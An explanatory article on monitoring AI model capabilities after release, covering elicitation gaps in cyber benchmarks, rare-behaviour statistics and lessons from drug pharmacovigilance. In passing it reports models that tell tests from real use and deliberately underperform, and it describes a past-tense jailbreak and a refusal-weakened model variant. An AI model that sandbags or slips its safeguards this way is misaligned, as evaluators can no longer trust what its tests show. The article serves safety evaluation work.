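# Monitoring AI capabilities after release when pre-release tests are incomplete

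## Why tests before release miss some of what a model can do

Post-release monitoring of AI capabilities means continuing to look for dangerous abilities in an AI model after people outside the company that built it have started using it, and changing the terms of use when somebody finds one. These general-purpose models learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and they gain skills that nobody programmed individually, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry or operating a computer. Some of these skills could help a user break into a network or make a weapon, so developers, and in some countries government institutes, test models before release. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and monitoring is a proposal for finding the abilities they miss.

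The nearest precedent is drug regulation. Regulators approve a drug based on trials that are too small and too short to reveal every harm. They then keep collecting reports from doctors and patients, and can change the label or withdraw the product. Advocates of a similar approach for AI combine releasing a model in steps, examining records of how people use it, paying outsiders who find abilities that the tests missed, and attaching conditions to the permission to release. Whether these measures protect people depends largely on speed, because finding an ability does little good if someone misuses it before anyone responds.

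### What a test can prove

A capability is anything that someone can get a model to do, whether or not the model normally does it. A pre-release test measures a model's capabilities before outside users have access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes three common forms. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more demanding form checks whether the model can supply a skill that experts regard as the bottleneck for an attacker, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The form that takes the most resources has volunteers attempt a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compares the two groups' success rates.

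Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice server. If the model gets in, the tester knows it has the ability, but if it fails, the tester knows only that this team, with this budget, did not find the ability. The model may lack the skill, or it may have been given a poor prompt, refused the task, lacked a tool it needed, or used up its allotted computing too early.

Let S(e) be the success rate a model reaches with a given kind and amount of effort e. For safety, the important value is the highest S(e) among all the efforts available to a determined user. A test measures S(e) only for the effort the testers chose, so its result is a lower bound on that maximum. The bound holds only if the test measures the intended skill, since a model that has memorised the answers can score above its real ability.

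The effort e is called elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found commitments on elicitation in seven of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both undertook to test versions of their models without the usual trained refusals, which rules out those refusals as the reason for a low score. Anthropic's policy also treated six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation as sufficient reason for a full new evaluation. OpenAI's policy called any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

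### How large the gap has been

The most quoted measurement combines results from two papers that tested different models on different sets of hacking exercises. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that success on the InterCode-CTF benchmark rose from 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 92% after five weeks of elicitation. (CTF stands for capture the flag, a game in which the player exploits a flaw in a program to recover a hidden string.) The 40% belongs to an older model, GPT-4, which solved 40 of the 100 tasks when *InterCode* (2023) introduced the benchmark, using exercises from a high-school-level practice site. The 92% comes from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which dropped 15 tasks, most of them because they needed internet resources that were no longer available, and allowed five attempts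 at each of the rest. Its system solved 79 of the 85 remaining tasks with GPT-4o alone, and its headline figure was 95%, with a second model, o1-preview, doing the planning.

Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in an imitation of the original set-up, which gives a fairer starting point. It solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. Most of the changes they then made were mundane. The model was given its full history of commands instead of the last five, and up to 3,500 characters of each result instead of 500. It had 30 turns instead of ten, common hacking tools already installed, and instructions to write out a thought before each action. No single change accounted for the result. The best version solved 81 tasks. With only ten turns it solved four fewer, and without the extra software it solved three fewer.

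Memorised answers may have inflated these figures. The model sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, which suggests that part of the benchmark was in its training data. When asked to guess flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. But memorised answers would also have helped the weaker set-up, so they probably explain only a small part of the gain.

A second case from 2024 separates the causes more clearly. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of security tests from Meta. In one category, the model reads a short program and must supply an input that overflows a buffer, which means writing data past the memory set aside for the buffer. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 when the prompt required it to give only an answer, with no room for reasoning. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project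 Zero, ran the same model in a system they called Naptime, which let it reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking. The average rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

| Test and model | Original set-up, one attempt | Original set-up, more attempts | New set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o (Turtayev and colleagues) | 26 of 85 | 43 of 85 in ten | 79 of 85 in five |
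| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo (Glazunov and Brand) | 0.02 | 0.20 in twenty | 0.71 in one, 1.00 in ten |

Repeated attempts alone did little to raise the buffer-overflow score. Every success that Glazunov and Brand got from the original prompt earned only partial credit, so without the tools the model never fully solved a task. Wording could matter as much as tools. When they added one sentence telling Google's smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, scoring 0.21 against 0.19, although Glazunov and Brand expected the extra sentence to help it too. They also warned that exercises with a known bug in a small program are far from independent security research, so a perfect score showed only the narrower skill.

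These models are long out of date, and evaluators now start with better tools. The gap has persisted because testers also limit the computing each run can use. They measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches the limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that higher limits substantially raised the scores of both older and newer models, with newer ones gaining more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, so the obstacle is more the number of tasks and repeats needed for a reliable estimate than the price of one attempt.

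The same effect appears in longer and more realistic exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get the gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, describes a range that models could finish only with a high enough limit. The range, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the leading models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about two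 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about fourteen hours with 50 million. If a safety threshold were set between those figures, the same model would fall below it when tested at the lower limit and above it at the higher one.

More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score stopped improving within its usual computing budget, and AISI suggests that gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as in code or mathematics. This whole body of evidence also has a selection effect, because researchers publish results like Naptime when the extra effort works. These cases show that the gap can be very large, but they are a poor guide to its typical size.

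### Why nobody knows how much the tests cover

Better elicitation raises the lower bound only on the skills that testers thought to examine. Test coverage is the share of a model's dangerous capabilities that the tests would reveal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses K-relevant for the set of behaviours and capabilities relevant to a model's use, and K-assessed for the set that evaluators have adequately assessed. If both sets contain only dangerous capabilities, coverage is the size of their overlap divided by the size of K-relevant.

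Evaluators can count the dangerous capabilities they find but not the total number a model has, because no list exists of the tasks a general-purpose model might perform. The model accepts any text, works with whatever programs a user connects to it, and can divide a job among copies of itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) judged it nearly impossible to test such a range exhaustively. If testers find four dangerous capabilities, coverage is 80% if the model has five and 1% if it has four hundred, and they can't tell which from the test results. Adding a fifth test improves coverage by an equally unknown amount. Tests can also miss rare behaviour, since a model that does something once in a million uses will probably not do it in a few thousand trials.

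The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the broader problem as an evaluation gap, meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Many benchmarks measure something other than the skill they are named after. Results also depend on who uses a model and for what, and testers cannot anticipate every use. One study cited in the report found that models adjusted to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

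Pre-release tests can overstate what a model can do as well as understate it. Models that do well on tidy test questions are often less useful on real work, so a high score can exaggerate both the danger and the benefit. Overestimating a capability leads regulators to impose unnecessary restrictions, which they can lift after later evidence, while underestimating it puts the capability in users' hands. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A larger token budget does not fix either problem. They also caution that a search that finds no risks does not imply that the risks are low. Several developers reasoned similarly in 2025 and released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological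 weapons.

### Missed, added and unblocked capabilities

A dangerous ability discovered after release may have been present in the model before release. Three cases are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

A missed capability is one that the model had at release but the tests did not reveal. GPT-4o's skill at hacking exercises is an example. Turtayev and colleagues list OpenAI's release report on GPT-4o among the work that had suggested such models could not do cybersecurity. They found the skill using well-known prompting methods and standard software, so testers could have found it with the means they had.

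An added capability is one that a model gains after release through new tools, methods or further training. For instance, researchers connected a language model to robotic laboratory equipment, and the combined system could synthesise chemicals. No test of the model alone would have shown this capability, because the model could not synthesise chemicals without the equipment.

An unblocked capability is one that the developer knew about and believed its safeguards had blocked. Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from using a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past this training, in which the user puts a harmful request in the past tense. In this case the original capability test was correct, but the developer was wrong to trust the safeguard.

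It can be unclear whether tests missed a capability or it was added later. If someone invents a better way of prompting after the tests, the model's parameters are unchanged, but testers could not have used the new method. A sensible rule is to count a capability as missed only if the means to elicit it were available at the time of the test. A high rate of missed capabilities is a reason to improve the tests, but even good tests are worth repeating because capabilities can be added later.

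In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much additions to a trained model could improve it. They surveyed five types of technique: tools, prompting, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the model would need to reach the same score without the technique. One small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3, which had taken more than 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools was above 20.

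Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computing would. Some techniques required further training, which typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The estimates are rough, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The gains are also often confined to one kind of task, and some techniques make each use of the model up to 100 times more expensive. The figures describe the models of 2023, but they still imply that people with far less money than the original developer can extend what a released model can do. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

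### The proposal and its five steps

A buffer has to be a guess about improvements that nobody has made yet. Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed correcting the guess as evidence came in. They asked developers to repeat a light version of the risk assessment on models already in use, for example every three months, with attention to new techniques. They also asked developers to create channels for reporting incidents, update restrictions promptly when the assessed risk changes, and keep the technical and legal ability to withdraw a model at short notice. If tests found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, they suggested watching the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months, before anyone treated it as safe.

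To enforce these duties, Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a government licence for wide deployment. A developer would keep the licence only while it met the safety standards, which they compared to how medicines are regulated. They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities and did not recommend it for the models of 2023. They also thought premature rules could burden developers, including those working on safety, and entrench large companies. Later work added detail on how to search for new capabilities. For example, Petrov and Volkov proposed bounties for better elicitation.

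Five things have to happen before the discovery of a capability protects anyone, whichever institutions are involved. First, someone has to find the capability, and that may be a researcher, the developer, an ordinary user or an attacker who doesn't want to tell anybody. Second, someone else has to confirm it, because a test can overstate what a model can do. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of their harder tests, on memory corruption, had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Third, the finder has to report the result to people with power over the model, who may not be the people who confirmed it. Fourth, those people have to decide whether to leave the model alone, strengthen a safeguard, narrow access or suspend use. Finally, the decision has to take effect for actual users.

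The feedback time is the sum of these five delays, counted from the model's release. If reviews happen every three months, a technique that appears the day after one assessment can wait almost three months for the next, even if the developer then acts within an hour. The last delay depends on how the developer released the model. The developer can change or end everyone's access to a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working.

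## How much use it takes to reveal a rare capability

How long it takes someone to find a capability depends on how rarely it appears and how heavily people use the model. The simplest calculation treats each use as independent. If a behaviour appears in a single use with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that appears on average once in a million uses, that chance is 1% in 10,000 test runs, 63% in a million and 95% in three million.

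### What a clean test rules out

Testers who have run n tests without seeing a behaviour usually want to know how common it could still be. The usual answer is the rate p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely, which they find by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this upper limit, which has 95% confidence, the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations as free of complications. It works for samples of more than about 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

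If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The rate may be far lower, but 10,000 runs are too few to establish that. At a billion requests a day, a behaviour with a rate of 3 in 10,000 would occur 300,000 times daily. A one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 1,000 times a day, and 10,000 test runs would have a 99% chance of missing it. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million takes three million runs in which the behaviour never appears.

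The same formula gives the waiting time after release. In the table below, 100,000 uses a day stands for a limited early release.

| Rate of the behaviour | Uses for a 95% chance of one occurrence | Time at 100,000 uses a day | Time at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82 years | 3 days |

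The table gives times until the behaviour occurs, but somebody still has to notice it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a reviewer or an automated filter catches one case in ten, n clean runs support a limit of only 30/n. After release, the share of cases reported can be much smaller, because a user who receives a dangerous answer may not recognise it or may prefer to keep quiet. If one occurrence in a thousand leads to a report, the four minutes in the table become three days.

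### Forecasting the worst query

The rule of three ignores differences between clean runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one occasion and harmful instructions on another. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even though one would produce harmful instructions once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that an answer to a query shows the behaviour in question the query's elicitation probability. The paper's method, developed mainly at Anthropic, measures this probability for a small set of test queries and predicts the highest value in a much larger set.

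The method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is about −3.1 for a probability of one in ten billion, −1.5 for one in a hundred and 0.4 for one half, so probabilities many orders of magnitude apart fit on one short scale. The next step is to rank the test queries. Among 1,000 queries, a fraction of 1/1,000 score as high as the top one, and 1/100 score as high as the tenth. Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

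log(fraction) = a × score + b

Extending the line to smaller fractions gives a predicted score for the worst of n queries. The fraction in that case is 1/n, so the predicted score is −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative. Converting the score back gives the predicted probability.

Suppose the tenth-highest score among 1,000 queries is −2.5 and the highest is −2.0, and that the line passes through both. The elicitation probabilities are then about 0.0005% and 0.06%, so a tester who took one answer per query would very probably not have seen the harmful answer. Along this line, the top score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries, so the predicted top score among 100,000 queries is −1.0, or a probability of 6.6%. Someone who repeated that top-scoring query 15 times could expect to get the harmful answer about once.

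The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that is a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to the way models improve with training, but the analogy is only suggestive. The main evidence for the method is therefore how well it forecasts.

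To test the forecasting method, researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured how likely four models were to reply to each query with one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, and they compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

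The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. More important for safety, the line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average to produce an overall error of 1.7. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

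A smaller experiment came closer to actual misuse. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key term from the instructions. Their predictions were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. They also correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether any query in the larger set would succeed more than half the time.

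Many queries that each have a small chance of producing a harmful answer can together be as dangerous as one query with a large chance. If a deployment receives 10,000 queries and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

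Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most about three orders of magnitude larger than their test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a jump of six. They expect the trend to continue, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries, which they judged too expensive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to improve this kind of forecast by fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores become easier to predict.

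### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes a great deal of sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did that sampling and then found a method that needs fewer samples. They gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

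| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single attempt was the model's most likely answer, while the 10,000 were random draws, so the comparison changes both the number of attempts and how answers were chosen. The judge is another possible source of error. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests by mistake over 10,000 attempts. But if the judge errs equally often on every model, the Olmo-3-7B figure means that false alarms account for at most 18% of requests, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

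Importance sampling needs fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusing. This altered model gives harmful answers much more often, so a few hundred samples include many of them. The researchers weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered model, so an answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model counts as one thousandth of an answer. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers, provided the altered model can produce every answer the original can. If the two models differ too much, a few answers with large weights dominate the total and make the estimate unreliable. The researchers therefore tune the alteration and mix in some of the original model's behaviour.

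The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method requires the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator can apply it to an open-weight model, but for a hosted model the developer has to run it or give the evaluator unusual access.

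Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword the requests without trying to get past any safeguard. The wording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700 with the worst of 25 rewordings. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to what users will get. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, but this was a fairly easy test because a random split puts versions of most requests in both groups.

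### Estimating the share of findings still to come

The forecasts so far concern a behaviour someone has already named. After release, the more worrying discoveries may be of a kind nobody thought to look for. In 1953 the mathematician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published a formula for estimating how likely the next finding is to be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of findings.

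Suppose testers have collected 200 findings about a model and sorted them by kind, and 12 of them are each the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. The reasoning is that a finding picked at random from the 200 has a 12/200 chance of being one of those 12, and so of being new to anyone who had seen only the other 199.

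Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software to find crashes. Böhme ran one on a widely used image library and counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input would follow a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer found no crashes in a week. Since a new kind of crash would count as a new species, these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a new kind of crash.

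Böhme also estimated how many paths remained undiscovered, which is harder. A related formula squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths once and 70 twice, which gives an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered paths and a total near 6,400. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had settled at 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high.

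A Good-Turing estimate of 6% for an AI model means that the kinds already seen account for about 94% of future findings of the same sort. But the share of all kinds that testers have found is still unknown, because the remaining 6% of findings might come from one moderately common capability or several hundred very rare ones. The formula also gives every kind equal weight, whether it is a spelling quirk or help with a weapon.

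Testers who check the estimate every day and stop when it looks good will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived an upper limit on the probability of a new failure that stays valid whenever the testers stop. Under one of their definitions, a failure is new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. They tried the method on records of real coding sessions, where it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking. The guarantee applies to a fixed mix of tasks, so new tools or a new group of users would require a new estimate.

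*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest attempt to count a model's knowledge rather than measure its behavior. The researchers repeatedly asked models to list mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sites, and used a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method to estimate how many more would appear with 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems. The estimated total was 1,194 for Mistral-7B, a small model, but only 201 for the far stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude could probably name many more but kept giving the same well-known ones in reply to that prompt, which suggests that the method measures something narrower than knowledge.

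### Random use and deliberate search

All of these estimates depend on which queries go into them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method needed as few as 200 queries and no access to a model's internals, but the prompts came from an artificial random process. Changing that process changed the rates substantially, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

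OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will behave badly by replaying real conversations. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Across the releases studied, the predicted rate of bad behaviour was typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were around tenfold. People may ask different things of a more capable model, but much of the error in these releases, especially in the worst cases, arose because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the environment the model worked in. The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI puts its limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

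Even a perfect copy of ordinary traffic would leave out the most dangerous users. The rate of a dangerous result is p = q × s, where q is the share of uses in which someone makes the right request with the right prompt and tools, and s is the chance that the model then succeeds. Suppose q is one in a billion and s is one half. At a billion uses a day, the result appears about every other day, and a sample of a million uses will almost certainly miss it. But for someone who knows the right set-up, q is 1, so about half of their attempts succeed.

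A capability is closer to s than to p. GPT-4 Turbo solved some buffer-overflow exercises only with Glazunov and Brand's tools. For those exercises, the rule of three would have given a valid upper limit on the success rate with the original prompt, but that limit would have badly understated what the model could do. Sampling like that of Angell and colleagues is better suited to unblocked capabilities, because it repeats a direct request until the model's refusal training fails. If a capability needs a debugger, a long plan or a specialist's guidance, repeating a short question will rarely reveal it.

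Skilled people also learn from failed attempts, while the formulas treat each attempt as independent of the last. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a random guesser succeeds about once in a million attempts. Someone who can check each choice before making the next has to try at most 40 options. Many steps in a cyberattack can be checked this way, such as writing code that either runs or crashes.

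Böhme saw a mild version of the problem. After ten minutes, the fuzzer's tests had exercised 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive search, which kept and modified inputs that had opened new paths. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt their queries to the model's answers. They considered searching for the worst prompt instead, but such a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice and miss behaviour that only other attacks would reveal. It also does not measure how often a behaviour occurs, so a developer needs both search results and estimates of the rate.

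### What a regulator can ask for

Regulators can still use these methods to check whether a test is large enough to support a developer's claim. If a developer says a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer less than once in 100,000 uses, supporting that claim takes 300,000 independent runs without such an answer. The regulator can also ask who or what judged the answers, how many harmful ones the judge would miss, and where the queries came from. The source of the queries matters because running one prompt 10,000 times gives weak evidence about a population of users, even though it gives good evidence about that prompt.

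Drug regulators already use the rule in this limited way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect is discovered only after approval, guidance tells companies to base its listed frequency on 3/n from the trials, not on the number of spontaneous reports. The 3/n figure can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, which a regulator may accept as the safer error.

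A regulator can also check a forecast made before release against what happens afterwards. If a developer predicts 10 cases per 100,000 conversations and then observes 50, either the users or the model differ from what the developer assumed in testing, which is a reason to investigate even if no single case did much harm. For kinds of failure that nobody predicted, a regulator could ask for the Good-Turing estimate from the developer's own testing. An estimate of 6% would be a reason to keep testing before widening access. An estimate near zero would show that this team, with these methods, had little left to find, and the regulator could then ask for testing by a different team with better tools.

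## How drug regulators find harms after approval, and how long it takes

Drug regulators need limits like 3/n because the trials behind an approval are small. They usually have at most about 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). Most of the main trials that support approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 people and follow them for six months or less, according to researchers cited by the medical news site MDedge. Regulators use pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from drugs already in use, to find harms that trials of this size miss. They have done this for long enough that researchers can measure how many years it takes to find a harm.

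### What a trial of 3,000 people misses

If none of the 3,000 people given a new drug in a trial has a particular reaction, the rule of three implies, with about 95% confidence, that its rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. A reaction that affects one person in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of that size, and doctors could easily take a single case for a coincidence. Once a million patients have taken the drug, about 100 will have had the reaction.

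A six-month trial cannot reveal damage that begins in the second year of treatment, however many people it enrolls. Trials also tend to leave out the very young, the very old and people with several illnesses, so they give little evidence about interactions between drugs. If 5% of the 3,000 volunteers take a certain blood thinner, only 150 people have tried it with the new drug, and even if none of them has a reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 2%.

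A small rise in a common illness is even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of the people in a trial would have a heart attack during the year without the drug, and 1.5% would with it. If 1,500 people take the drug and 1,500 take a placebo, there would be about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, a gap that chance produces fairly often. Among a million users, the same rise would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks a year. Each would look like the heart attacks doctors see every week, so few doctors would suspect the drug.

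### Reports from doctors and patients

The oldest method of finding such harms is to ask people to report them. Patients, carers, doctors and manufacturers can report a suspected reaction. According to Balendran and colleagues, a good report gives the drug, dose and batch, the reaction and its outcome, and whatever else the patient was taking. In March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, where it is also combining reports on vaccines, medical devices, food and cosmetics. Staff search the reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new problem and need checking.

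Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%. Most serious reactions went unreported too. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospital studies it stayed at 95% for serious reactions. In studies of one specific serious reaction to one specific drug, it was 85%.

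The variation between studies is as much of a problem as the average. The middle half of the under-reporting estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so ten reports could mean 56 cases or 500, and a regulator can't correct for this by multiplying by a fixed number. When doctors don't report, it is mostly because they forget, lack time, or are unsure that the drug was to blame. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues review these causes in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023), starting from their earlier finding that health workers' knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to whether they report.

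### Picking a signal out of the reports

A database of reports counts people who were harmed but not those who took the drug and stayed well, so it cannot give a rate of harm. Analysts instead compare drugs with each other. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) shows whether one kind of reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If a new drug had 400 reports, 12 of them about liver damage, the PRR would compare that 3% share with the share for other drugs.

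| | Liver damage | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver damage accounts for 12/400, or 3%, of the new drug's reports and 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the rest. The PRR is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis required a signal to have a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a count is from the number expected by chance. If liver damage made up 1% of the new drug's reports, as it does for the others, there would be four such reports, so chi-squared is roughly (12 − 4)²/4, or 16. The example meets all three conditions, so it counts as a signal.

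The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver damage. If doctors also sent in 800 reports of nausea caused by the drug, the 12 liver cases would be 1% of 1,200 reports and the PRR would drop to 1, even though the danger to the liver had not changed. A low PRR therefore does not prove that a drug is safe. A high PRR can come from the illness that the drug treats, since people with a liver disease will have liver problems whatever they take. It can also come from a news story that prompts doctors to report one reaction and not others.

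Evans and colleagues tried the method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain's Yellow Card database. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998, and someone had to review them all. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patient's disease, and 17%, about 82 signals, needed further work. The high share of known reactions is mildly reassuring, because it means that the method picks up real effects.

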